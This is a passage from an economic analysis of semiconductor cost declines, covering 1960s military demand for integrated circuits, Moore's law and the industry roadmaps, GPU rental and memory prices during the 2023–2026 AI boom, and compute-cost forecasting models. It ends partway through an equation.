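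Recent government subsidies could come close to the outside shock economists would need to measure that effect. Goldberg and colleagues list $39 billion from the United States in 2022 and several large Asian and European programs since 2020. Governments have increasingly justified such spending by the need for national security and secure supplies, rather than by a belief that chips were about to improve. But many programs also pay for research directly, so economists would have to separate the effect of that research from that of the extra orders.

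## Historical accounts: government buyers, industry roadmaps and a self-fulfilling prediction

The US government gave chipmakers an earlier boost in the 1960s, when it bought nearly all of the first integrated circuits, for use in missiles and spacecraft. Contracts, company papers and interviews give some idea of how those orders helped the industry. Historians have also used such records to study another explanation for the long fall in costs, that chipmakers kept up with Moore's law because each expected the others to.

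### Missiles and spacecraft as the first market

*Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND Corporation paper on the government's role in microelectronics, reproduces sales figures that Tilton compiled in 1971. Tilton estimated the government figures for 1962 to 1964.

| Year | Total sales of integrated circuits | Sales to the US government | Sales to others | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | – | 100% |
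| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | $1 million | 94% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | $6 million | 85% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | $22 million | 72% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | $70 million | 53% |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | $130 million | 43% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | $197 million | 37% |

The government accounted for about 70% of the growth in sales between 1962 and 1965, but only 25% between 1965 and 1968. Its purchases kept rising, but its share fell because other customers' purchases rose much faster.

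Two government decisions created most of the early market for integrated circuits. In 1962 NASA announced that the guidance computer for its Apollo Moon program would use them, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II nuclear missile. According to the Computer History Museum, Texas Instruments won a contract that fall to develop 13 custom circuits for the missile's guidance system, and by 1965 Minuteman used more integrated circuits than Apollo. Private companies were more cautious. IBM, the largest private customer of every major chipmaker in 1960, decided against integrated circuits for its new System/360 computers.

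There is much less evidence on prices than on sales. According to an account quoted in an online forum thread, *Elon Musk's Martian Fantasy*, Apollo's engineers paid $1,000 per chip in their first order, $15 in 1963 and $1.58 in 1969. That is a fall of 31% a year after 1963. These figures are only a rough guide, and the same account gives the government's share of purchases in 1963 as 85%, compared with Tilton's 94%.

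The drop from $1,000 to $15 also overstates how quickly chips became cheaper to make. By 1963 the engineers were ordering 3,000 chips at a time, and bulk buyers then paid less than half as much per transistor as small buyers. Some sellers also cut prices before their costs had fallen. *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (Tuomi, 2002) recounts that in the early 1960s Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor promised to sell chips for much less than they then cost to make, because he expected costs to drop quickly. In May 1964, when the government was still buying about 85% of integrated circuits, the trade magazine Electronics (1964) reported that some observers thought a price war had begun.

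### What military buyers required

The armed forces wanted integrated circuits mainly because their electronic equipment kept failing. A 1952 study found that 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment did not work satisfactorily because of vacuum tube problems. Transistors were more reliable, but the number of parts grew quickly. Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age* (about 1965) reports a 12-fold increase in active electronic components from the B-17 bomber of World War II to the B-58.

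In 1958 the Air Force asked for devices that were at least ten times as reliable as existing components, and much smaller and cheaper than the circuits they replaced. Such a gain in reliability can make a large difference in a system with many parts. Suppose a system has 1,000 parts, each with a 99.9% chance of surviving a mission, and fails if any part does. Its chance of surviving is only 37% (0.999^1000). If each part is ten times less likely to fail, the system's chance rises to 90%. Military buyers also needed chips that could withstand high temperatures and radiation.

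Slomovic, drawing on work by the economist Richard Levin, describes several ways these contracts helped manufacturers. The government paid high prices for the first units, which made it worthwhile for companies to enter the market, and it paid in installments as work progressed. Military engineers gave detailed reports on how the chips performed. The government also wanted a second company to be able to make each part, so the original maker often had to share its know-how. This sharing is one way production at one company could have lowered costs at others, an effect Irwin and Klenow later estimated for memory chips.

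### Did government orders start the price decline?

General Bernard Schriever, who led Air Force Systems Command, wrote that the birth and growth of integrated circuits "can be directly attributed" to Defense Department policy, Air Force management and industry's response. His organization had an interest in taking credit, and his claim about their invention is weak, because Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first working integrated circuit in 1958 without government funding. The Army, Navy and Air Force were each funding a different way to miniaturize electronics, and Kilby's circuit did not fit any of their programs. Noyce then worked out how to manufacture such circuits using a process that Fairchild had developed for transistors. Slomovic quotes a 1977 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which concluded that almost none of the major innovations in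 semiconductors came directly from defense-sponsored projects.

But Texas Instruments may have spent its own money because it expected the government to buy the result. Slomovic reports that Kilby knew of the government's interest, and that the company apparently had only military customers in mind. After Kilby's demonstration, the Air Force gave the company a $1.15 million contract to design and make silicon circuits. The private funding is therefore evidence that the invention did not come from government research, but not that government demand played no part in it.

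Slomovic finds it tempting to believe that the industry would have emerged anyway, with government money speeding it up by a few years at best. Telephone exchanges and large computers would eventually have needed smaller and more reliable circuits. But if the decline in transistor costs had started three years later and then continued at its historical rate of 39% a year, a transistor would have cost about 4.5 times as much at any given date. Even if government orders launched the industry, they can't explain why costs kept falling quickly for decades after other customers had taken over.

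Tuomi notes that Moore often said the military was not an important driver of the industry after 1962. This is hard to reconcile with Tilton's figures, in which the government was still the main customer in 1965. Moore may have meant, more plausibly, that military buyers no longer determined which chips companies developed.

### How Moore's plot became a target

According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020), Moore also used his 1965 plot to push for better products and manufacturing processes, sell Fairchild's and later Intel's chips, and beat competitors. Intel could keep up the pace only if other companies developed the necessary materials and equipment in time. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted Moore's law throughout the industry, then set up formal roadmaps to guide the direction and speed of innovation.

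Moore remembered a more casual beginning. In a 2005 interview, he said he didn't think anyone was planning their business around his 1975 forecast. The two accounts are compatible if the forecast became influential only later. Company papers from the time are usually better evidence of motives than memories 30 years later, but a plan to influence an industry doesn't prove that the industry changed course.

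The prediction also changed. In 1965 Moore described the chip with the lowest cost per component, but by 1975 he was plotting the most complex chips available. In 1979 he called the curve a limit on what was achievable, and most of the Intel chips he plotted fell below it, some by a factor of 1,000. His graph showed no chips from 1965 to 1968, because no product in those years had come close to the limit. In 1977 Noyce published the same data in two widely read articles without explaining how Moore had chosen the chips, so readers could easily conclude that progress had been smoother than it was.

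The gap in the graph is evidence about demand. Chipmakers in the late 1960s could manufacture more complex circuits than they knew how to sell. Each customer wanted a different design, and Moore recalled discussing how to design, make and test several hundred new types of chip every week, in batches of only 10 to 100. Calculators and memory chips solved the problem because manufacturers could sell huge numbers of identical chips and spread the design cost over all of them. For costs to keep falling, the industry needed many customers who wanted the same product, not just a large total demand.

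### How the roadmaps worked

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, published national roadmaps in 1994 and 1997. An international roadmap followed, in which experts from around the world agreed on what the industry would need and when. Its 2001 edition extended to 2016. According to the 2022 blog post *Moore's law was a socially constructed project*, the international roadmap specified in detail how each part of the manufacturing process had to perform, so that the many companies supplying a chip factory could coordinate their work.

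Suppliers needed such dates because they depended on one another. A machine that prints finer lines is of little use until other companies have developed suitable light-sensitive chemicals, masks and etching equipment. A supplier that finishes two years early has no one to sell to, and if it finishes two years late, chipmakers may have already chosen a competitor.

The historian Cyrus Mody explained in IEEE Spectrum that chipmakers also came to do less long-range research of their own. Fairchild and Intel kept their researchers close to the factory floor and left basic research to companies such as IBM and RCA. Over time, more of this work shifted to equipment makers, universities and research consortia. These organizations could all work toward the same published targets without seeing everything the others were doing.

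The roadmap divided the life of a chip into four stages: demonstration, market introduction, production and lowest cost. Production began when the leading manufacturer was shipping a chip in volume and a second manufacturer had followed within three months. For example, companies demonstrated a one-gigabit DRAM chip in 1997 and introduced it in 1999, and the 2001 roadmap projected volume production in 2003. A supplier could use these stages to tell when chipmakers would need a few machines for development and when they would need enough to fill a factory.

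In the late 1990s, the roadmap committee shortened the expected doubling time for the number of components on a chip from three years to two. In the National Academies' *Economic Growth and Semiconductor Productivity*, the record of a symposium from around 2001, Flamm said that, on his assumptions, this change would speed up the yearly fall in DRAM cost from 30% to 41%. He also suggested that Moore's law might be a self-fulfilling prophecy, which "happened because everyone believed it was going to happen".

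### Why companies feared falling behind

In Mody's account, such a prophecy fulfils itself because executives at each company feel they have to keep up with Moore's law, since they believe their competitors and partners will. If missing the target is expensive enough, companies will try to meet it without anyone enforcing it.

The market for 64K DRAM chips around 1980 shows how expensive it could be to enter late. The first companies to sell a new memory chip could increase production and lower their costs while prices were still high. Later entrants had higher costs and had to match prices that were already falling. Most American manufacturers tried to introduce new techniques that would also prepare them for the next generation of chips, and technical problems delayed them. Japanese manufacturers improved their existing designs instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. By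 1983 they had about three-quarters of the world's DRAM market.

This happened more than a decade before the 1994 roadmap, so competition could keep companies on schedule without one. From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, the transistor density of DRAM chips doubled about every 26 months. At most, the roadmaps could have maintained or sped up a pace the industry had already reached.

Keeping up technically did not guarantee a profit either. In the mid-1980s Intel had a leading design and process for one-megabit DRAM, but Moore estimated that the company would have to spend $400 million on factories to win a significant share of the market. No one was making money from memory chips at the time, so Intel's managers did not expect a return on that investment and left the DRAM business, even though they believed in Moore's law as much as anyone.

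### Tuomi's objections

Tuomi argues that Moore's law never accurately described the industry and did not drive its progress. He found that the number of transistors on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the 1970s, every 33 months after Intel introduced the 80386 in the 1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. The number then rose quickly when Intel began to put more memory on the processor chip itself.

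The popular version of the law, with a doubling every 18 months, fits these data badly. Starting from the 2,250 transistors on Intel's first microprocessor in 1971, it predicts about 1.5 billion by 2000, but the Pentium 4 had 42 million. A doubling every two years predicts 52 million, a fairly small error after 29 years. Tuomi's data therefore refute the 18-month version and a steady rate of doubling, but they are consistent with a long-run average of about two years.

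The irregularity is a problem for the prophecy account, because companies can't all follow a target if they disagree about what it is. The international roadmap of 2001 defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months, but its near-term forecasts for processors were based on a doubling every three years. The companies that built chip factories probably focused more on the detailed dates and specifications than on Moore's law. If so, the roadmaps could have coordinated the industry even though Moore's law described its progress poorly.

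Tuomi also argues that demand played a limited role. In his view, companies invested heavily in better chips without knowing what people would use them for, and progress was faster than it would have been if supply and demand had been in balance. But he also describes how new markets repeatedly rescued the industry. Digital clocks and calculators came first, then larger computers, the IBM personal computer in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s. Most of the innovations that created these markets came from outside the chip industry.

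His argument is therefore strong against the idea that customers asked for each improvement in advance, but much weaker against the idea that sales paid for the improvements. Intel, for example, left the DRAM business when expected sales were too low. Tuomi also cites economist Robert Gordon's suggestion that chips had to improve quickly because customers gained less and less from extra computing power. On this view, weak demand for existing products can speed up innovation, because a company has to offer something much better to make another sale.

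### Targets that failed, and a target that slipped

Several other technical targets in the same industry worked less well, which suggests that shared belief is not enough to produce progress. The Army spent $26 million between 1957 and 1963 on its Micromodule program, in which manufacturers stacked small standard parts into blocks, but the integrated circuit made the approach obsolete. In 1979 the Defense Department started a program to develop very fast chips for weapons. Contractors met the first goal, a fivefold improvement on the best laboratory chips, while the program's cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. Slomovic reports that the military had little success in getting the chips into its equipment, partly because it had become less willing to risk new technology.

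Shared pessimism wasn't self-fulfilling either. Around 1980, many chipmakers expected that printing circuits with light would stop being practical by the middle of the decade, and some spent heavily on alternatives. But engineers kept improving the method, and it remained the standard. These cases suggest that a shared target can determine when improvements arrive, but only if engineers can reach it by improving methods they already have and customers will pay for each step.

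The target also could not keep chips getting faster as Dennard scaling broke down. At the National Academies symposium, Randall Isaac of IBM compared Intel's 486 processor of 1989 with the Pentium 4 of 2001. If Intel had only shrunk the 486 as lithography improved, its power density would have stayed at about 2.5 watts per square centimeter. Isaac calculated that adding transistors at the pace of Moore's law would have raised it to 10 watts. The Pentium 4 reached 29.5 watts. Clock speeds stalled within a few years, although companies had strong reasons to keep raising them.

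The benefit to manufacturing costs shrank as well. The 2022 blog post reproduces estimates of what a foundry would have charged in 2020 to make the same chip on different process nodes. The estimated price was $2,433 at 90 nanometers, $453 at 28 nanometers, $233 at 7 nanometers and $238 at 5 nanometers. Moving from 7 to 5 nanometers saved nothing at first, so companies could introduce a new node on schedule without making transistors any cheaper. However, the 5-nanometer factories had only just started mass production, and their equipment was still new.

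Intel's history also counts against the prophecy account. According to Lécuyer, pursuing Moore's law and managing the roadmaps helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s. If commitment to the target had been enough, Intel should have been the last company to lose its lead. A weaker version fits better, in which companies put in whatever effort they needed to stay on schedule, as long as they could afford it. The large rise in research spending per doubling is consistent with this version but doesn't prove it.

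Historians can use archives to establish who proposed a target, what they hoped to gain and which companies changed their plans in response. To measure the target's effect, they would also need to know what those companies would have done without it. For example, Flamm attributed the switch from a three-year to a two-year cycle partly to competition and partly to what had become technically possible, and Isaac said that a new generation of lithography had turned out to be easier than expected. Flamm estimated that the switch sped up the fall in DRAM costs from 30% a year to 41%. If chipmakers would have stayed on a three-year cycle without the roadmap, it accounts for all of that acceleration. If they would have moved to a 2.5-year cycle anyway, costs would have fallen by 35% a year, and the roadmap accounts for only about half of the acceleration.

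## Market data from the AI boom, 2023 to 2026: what a surge in demand did to prices

The AI boom since 2023 has tested the idea that computing gets cheaper as the industry sells more of it. According to Epoch AI, buyers spent $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a 16-fold rise after inflation. Over roughly the same period, the rent for an H100 fell by almost half, which is consistent with the idea. In 2026, however, demand outgrew supply and rents rose steeply, even for the H100, which had been on sale since 2022.

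### From one shortage to the next

The longest consistent series is for one-year H100 contracts. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers and customers every month and reports the middle half of the prices they give. Most GPU rentals by value are under contracts rather than by the hour, and one-year contracts react quickly when capacity becomes scarce. These are some of the hourly prices in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*:

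| Period | One-year H100 contract | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $2.80 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

The midpoint fell 44% between early 2023 and October 2025, or about 21% a year. In China, KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply, but experts say no cause for panic* reported that monthly H100 rents fell from 120,000–180,000 yuan to about 75,000. Such a fall is normal for an aging chip. In Aizcorbe and Kortum's model of the chip industry, an old chip loses value as fast as newer ones improve, so the fall doesn't show that H100s became cheaper to produce as more were made.

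H100 rents rose 41% in six months, though most people in the market had expected them to fall further once the Blackwell generation arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to AI agents that write software, to image and video generation, and to the spread of models that anyone can download and run. By March 2026, customers could hardly find an H100, H200 or B200 to rent for any length of time, and they had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

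When price and quantity rise together, the usual explanation is that buyers want more at any given price. A better chip or a new factory would have raised the quantity but lowered the price. 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reports that H100 rents rose nearly 60% over the year to November 2026, but notes that some analysts attribute the rise to tighter credit.

Credit probably had a smaller effect than demand. Suppose a provider borrows $50,000 for each GPU, including its share of the server and network, and repays the loan over four years. To cover the repayments, the provider needs to earn $1.72 an hour from each GPU at 8% interest and $1.96 at 14%, which is only 14% more. Tight credit could have a larger effect if it stopped providers from buying chips at all. But Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending October 25, 2026, up 110% in a year, so providers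 as a whole were still buying.

### B200 rents and the disagreement between indexes

Rents for the newer B200 rose faster, but estimates of the rise vary widely. The figures below come from Ornn, SemiAnalysis and Silicon Data, companies that track rents. The investor Tunguz reported Ornn's spring figures for the B200, and BeInCrypto's *Nvidia’s Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper* reported Ornn's spring figures for the H200. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, gives the autumn figures from Ornn and SemiAnalysis, and 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* gives those from Silicon Data.

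| Chip and contract | Index | Period in 2026 | Change in hourly rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, spot | Ornn | Early March to April | $2.31 to $4.95 (+114%) |
| H200, spot | Ornn | Three weeks in May | $7 to about $4 (about −40%) |
| B200, spot | Ornn | Early September to early December | $6.38 to $8.92 (+40%) |
| B200, spot | SemiAnalysis | Early September to early December | $5.52 to $6.62 (+20%) |
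| B200, spot | Silicon Data | May to November | +28% |
| B200, 12 months | Silicon Data | May to November | +22% |
| B200, 24 months | Silicon Data | May to November | +14% |

Spot rents are for short periods at the current market price, so they vary much more than contract rents. A single index can also fail to show a shortage. SemiAnalysis' composite index for the H100, which combines online prices with its contract survey, stayed at about $2.80 from November 2025 to March 2026, while the midpoint for one-year contracts rose 36%. This is probably because providers rarely change their fixed prices for on-demand rentals (those without a long commitment), so when demand rises, the chips sell out before the price moves.

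Advertised prices can also be well above what customers pay. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals from neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised on-demand price was $3.53. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports both figures but does not name the index behind either one.

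The B200 may no longer offer cheaper computing than the older H100 to customers who rent by the hour. It performs about 2.5 times as many operations per second as the H100, based on Dally's figures for peak speed and Epoch AI's method of counting bits. In April 2026 it rented for $3.68 an hour on SemiAnalysis' composite index, about 1.3 times as much as the H100, so each dollar bought almost twice the performance. On November 28, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 and the H100 at $2.95. At 3.2 times the H100's price, the B200 delivered less performance per dollar, though the comparison is rough because this index is also unnamed. Customers may accept the higher price because the B200 has 2.4 times as much memory, which large models need.

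### Unsold servers in late November 2026

At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" that had appeared in recent weeks. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a summary of that report, stated that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% within weeks. Eugene Cheah, who runs Featherless AI, had leased B200s and B300s for three to five years at 20% below the average October rent. SpaceX had cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to $10 to $12, although Elon Musk said that prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising.

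The summary attributes the fall to a temporary surplus of chips on the American market, caused by a new US export rule, and to lower demand, caused by expensive loans and delays in building data centers. Some AI developers also had more capacity than they needed. Brokers told The Information that startups were quietly looking for others to take over their servers (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*), and Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that Anthropic was handing back chips.

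The companies that track spot rents saw much less change. Ornn's on-demand price for the B200 fell 8.8% between November 8 and 24, but in early December the company's head of markets called this a one-time dip. Silicon Data's head of research had seen no evidence of weaker demand. Finn Puklowski, who runs the neocloud General Compute, estimated that the export rule might free about 1 gigawatt of capacity, enough for roughly 480,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips by SemiAnalysis' conversion. He did not expect an extreme glut, but his company rents out chips, which gives him a reason to play down the risk.

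Long-term and spot rents can move differently because a multi-year rent depends on expected future spot rents. Suppose a provider expects spot rents of $6, $5 and $4 over the next three years and offers a three-year contract at the average, $5. If it then learns that supply will grow faster and now expects $6, $3 and $1.50, the contract price falls 30% to $3.50, even though today's spot rent hasn't changed.

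Silicon Data's figures fit this explanation, because rents rose less for longer contracts. Expectations had been different in April, when SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some companies were paying more than the current on-demand price to secure chips for later. The reported fall in multi-year rents is therefore better evidence that people expected the shortage to end than that it had ended.

### Where the price of a B200 goes

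Epoch AI's estimate of $6,400 for making a B200 covers several components. If the chip sells for $35,000, the middle of the reported range, the money divides as follows:

| Part of the price | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | $2,900 | 8% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 3% |
| Silicon and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 3% |
| Processor silicon | $900 | 3% |
| Other parts | about $500 | 1% |
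| Nvidia's gross profit | $28,600 | 82% |

Research and other operating expenses take up little of this profit. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia had $8.2 billion in operating expenses and made an operating profit of $64.0 billion on revenue of $96.2 billion. Its gross margin for the whole company was 75%, lower than the margin on a single chip. Epoch AI explains that most Blackwell chips are sold inside larger systems, whose other parts probably have lower margins.

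The table shows that buyers would gain little if practice made production cheaper. Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% of B200 packages pass their final test. Each failure wastes about $3,800 in silicon and memory, so a loss of $1,000 per good chip corresponds to a pass rate of about 79%. Raising the pass rate to 95% would reduce the loss to $200 and cut production cost by about 12%. That saving is only about 2% of the selling price, and Nvidia would not have to pass it on.

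Changes in Nvidia's markup can affect the price of compute more than changes in production cost do. Raymond James roughly estimates that the H100 cost $3,320 to make, and it sold for about $30,000 in 2023. The B200 costs almost twice as much to make but is 2.5 times as fast, so production cost per operation fell about 23%. Purchase price per operation fell about 53%. On these figures, a lower markup accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in purchase price (on a logarithmic scale). If the H100 instead cost $4,500 to make, the lower markup accounts for only about a quarter. Either way, the fall in purchase price per operation from one generation to the next overstates the fall in production cost.

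The boom has greatly increased Nvidia's sales without much changing its gross margin. The margin was 74.6% in the autumn quarter of 2024 and 73.4% a year later, while revenue grew from $35.1 billion to $57.0 billion. In the autumn quarter of 2026, revenue was $115.8 billion and the margin was 74.8%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Prices can still rise when the margin is constant, because to keep a 75% margin Nvidia has to charge $4 more for every extra dollar its chips cost to make.

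Nvidia expects a margin of 71% to 72% next quarter. Its margin would fall to that level if its costs rose about 13% while prices stayed the same, or if prices fell about 12% while costs stayed the same. A change in the mix of products it sells could have the same effect, and its new Rubin systems have begun to ship.

### The memory shortage

Memory is the clearest case of AI demand making a component scarce. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. Memory's share rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, partly because each chip has more of it. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM and its B300 has 288, so spending on memory would have risen even at a constant price per gigabyte.

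Only three companies make HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (May 2026) reported that all three had effectively sold out and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. The shortage would have been worse without US export controls, which closed off most of the Chinese market and left more HBM for American buyers.

The shortage has spread to ordinary memory because HBM consists of stacked DRAM chips, and the same companies make the DRAM for phones and computers. A factory that switches to HBM makes less ordinary DRAM. SemiAnalysis estimated that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for LPDDR5, used in phones and thin laptops, were heading for about four times their level a year earlier, and those for DDR5, used in desktop computers and servers, for about five times.

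The effect on the price of a device depends on how much of its cost is memory. Suppose a phone contained $30 worth of memory before the shortage. At four times the price, the memory costs $90 more. If the phone maker passes on exactly this increase, the price rises by 45% for a $200 phone and 9% for a $1,000 phone with the same memory. A computer that contained $40 worth of DDR5 would cost $160 more. Manufacturers can delay the increase if they have older supply contracts, or avoid part of it by fitting less memory. If they fit less memory, the price stays the same but the customer gets a worse device.

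AI companies are paying more too. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026) notes that Microsoft planned $190 billion of capital spending for its 2026 fiscal year, about $25 billion of it because of higher component prices. Microsoft would therefore pay about 15% more for the same equipment. Meta also cited component prices when it raised its 2026 spending plan by $10 billion. Expensive memory quickly pushed up the price of Nvidia's servers too, according to Liu's *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable*.

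Higher server prices then made the rental shortage worse. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised prices by more than their component costs had risen, to protect themselves against further increases. Some cloud companies could no longer expect a good return, so they postponed or abandoned new data centers.

### Why prices rise before supply does

The number of AI chips on the market this year depends mostly on factories and orders from earlier years. When demand grows faster than planned, the price has to rise until enough buyers drop out. With a constant demand elasticity, the rise is:

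price multiplier = (growth in demand ÷ growth in supply)^(1 ÷ elasticity)

Growth in demand here means growth in the quantity buyers would want at the old price. Suppose demand triples while supply doubles. If the elasticity of demand is 1.5, the price rises by 31%, because many customers cut back as it rises. If the elasticity is 0.5, the price rises by 125%. SemiAnalysis describes demand in early 2026 as relatively inelastic, because many customers thought AI tools were worth several times what they cost.

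Expectations can widen these swings. When cloud companies see rents rising, they order hardware early to avoid paying more later, which makes chips scarcer. If the chips arrive after demand has slowed, the companies have to cut rents to fill their data centers.

High rents also give companies a strong reason to add supply. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reports that a cloud company could recover the cost of a B200 in about nine months. At Ornn's December rent of $8.92 an hour, nine months of continuous use brings in about $58,600, which covers the chip and leaves more than $18,000 for other costs. A provider needs longer if it rents out its chips on cheaper long contracts or leaves some idle.

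A factory can increase supply within months by wasting less material, and wartime aircraft plants found better ways of working when they ran short of capacity. New production lines take longer, and a new chip design can take years. A surge in demand may therefore raise prices for a year or two even if it eventually lowers costs.

### Signs that supply is responding

Packaging is the best example of a shortage that has already eased. In late 2024 and early 2025, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used almost all the capacity of TSMC's CoWoS process, which joins processors to HBM. TSMC expanded during 2025, and by year-end the four companies were using about 80% to 85% of a larger supply. Memory then became the main constraint. Leading-edge processor silicon was easier to get. The four companies used only about 11% of the world's capacity for it and could outbid makers of phone and computer chips,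 which gave AI developers more chips without new factories.

Buyers are now paying to speed up the expansion. By May 2026, large customers had reportedly offered to fund new production lines for SK Hynix, including the lithography machines. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to its November filing. Such promises make it safer for suppliers to build factories before the final customers have paid. The investor site Parameter estimates that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan to spend about $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, but much of that will go to chips and buildings rather than new chip factories.

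Spending on new designs has also grown, though more slowly than sales. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research as well as sales and administration, were $5.8 billion in the autumn quarter of 2025. The company expects them to be about $11 billion in the quarter ending in January 2027. As a share of revenue, they would fall from about 10% to between 8% and 9%. If research drives progress, the boom should help, but not in proportion to the rise in sales.

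Nvidia's high margins have attracted competitors. In the second quarter of 2026, Google began to record revenue from selling its TPU systems to other companies. EconoTimes reports that the investment bank Evercore ISI expects these sales to reach $75 billion in 2027 and $113 billion in 2028. The 2027 forecast is about 17% of Nvidia's current yearly data center revenue. OpenAI also has its own chip, Jalapeño, and The Information reported in December that OpenAI was in talks to install it in a data center. Competition from such chips could make Nvidia lower its margins, which would reduce purchase prices even if production costs stayed the same.

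Nvidia is also supporting demand directly. According to 中财网, it has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees for its cloud customers. The guarantees may help these customers borrow and build, but they also mean some orders depend on Nvidia's own finances. If rents fell sharply, Nvidia could lose sales and have to cover its customers' debts at the same time.

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) shows that GPU rents rose in 2026 while the price customers pay per token fell steeply. Phillips attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Usage surged, but growth in spending slowed sharply, most of all among the companies that used AI the most. If this continues, chipmakers may get less money for expansion than the growth in usage suggests.

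### How much three years of data can show

The boom is good evidence that a surge in demand raises prices when supply can't keep up. It is much weaker evidence about the long-run trend, partly because three years is short. If the price-performance of AI chips varies from year to year as much as the cost of transistors did, with a standard deviation of 0.24 in the continuous rate, a three-year average has a standard error of 0.24 ÷ √3 = 0.14. Growth would then have to average about 97% a year, compared with a trend of 49%, before we could be reasonably confident that it had sped up.

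The chips sold so far also come from decisions made before most of the money arrived. Nvidia announced even its Blackwell generation in March 2024, little more than a year into the boom, so the profits of 2025 and 2026 could not have paid for the design. If those profits speed up progress, the effect should appear in later chips and in memory from factories still under construction.

The boom also depended partly on technical progress. People wanted more AI chips because AI models had become more useful, partly because earlier chips had made them affordable to train. Export rules, credit conditions and Nvidia's guarantees changed during the same years. Economists studying the war could compare factories whose orders grew at different rates, but there is no similar market without a boom to compare with this one.

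More time will help only if researchers separate production costs from prices. If a glut develops in 2027, rents and Nvidia's margin could drop sharply, and buyers would get much more computing per dollar. To tell whether the boom had also made chips cheaper to produce, researchers would need the cost of each operation and each gigabyte of memory from the new factories, adjusted for changes in suppliers' margins.

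## Forecasting models: what each explanation implies for the future cost of AI compute

AI companies and governments have to plan for the cost of compute years ahead, before anyone knows whether the AI boom has made chips cheaper to produce. Any forecast they use depends on an assumption about what drives price-performance. A forecaster who extends the past trend assumes that it will continue regardless of sales, while one who ties progress to research assumes that it will speed up or slow down with research budgets. The two methods give similar answers as long as sales and research budgets keep growing, but they would give different answers if AI spending slumped or AI systems took over chip design.

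### From the calendar to research budgets

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, an early forecast of when advanced AI would arrive, used a time trend. It extended past growth in price-performance at one doubling every 2.5 years, or 32% a year.

Davidson (2023), in a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, replaced the date with research spending. The report simulates how quickly AI could go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it, and the cost of computing is one part of that simulation. In its simplest form, the hardware model is:

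growth of performance per dollar = 5 × growth of cumulative research spending

Both rates are continuous, and cumulative spending means everything companies have ever spent on hardware research. Each time this total doubles, performance per dollar doubles about five times. Before the AI boom the total grew by about 5% a year, which implies that performance per dollar grew by about 25% a year, doubling in a little under three years.

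The delay comes from using a running total of research spending. Davidson guessed that once investors recognized AI's potential, yearly spending would grow by 17% instead of 5%. But the new money is small at first compared with everything spent before, so the total's yearly growth rate takes about eight years to pass 10%. By this formula, performance per dollar would rise 3.5-fold in the first four years, compared with 2.7-fold without the extra money. After ten years, it would have risen 67-fold instead of 12-fold. Davidson thought this response might be too slow, because spending could more than double in a single jump, but also doubted that the industry could use so much money effectively.

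The figure of 5, like Bloom and co-authors' estimate of research productivity, assumes that research caused the progress. It is close to the ratio of two steady growth rates (25% ÷ 5%), so it would be the same if progress had depended only on the passage of time.

### GATE's equation and its ceiling

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, also makes hardware depend on research, but adds a physical limit:

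growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ × (ln Hmax − ln H) ÷ (ln Hmax − ln H0)

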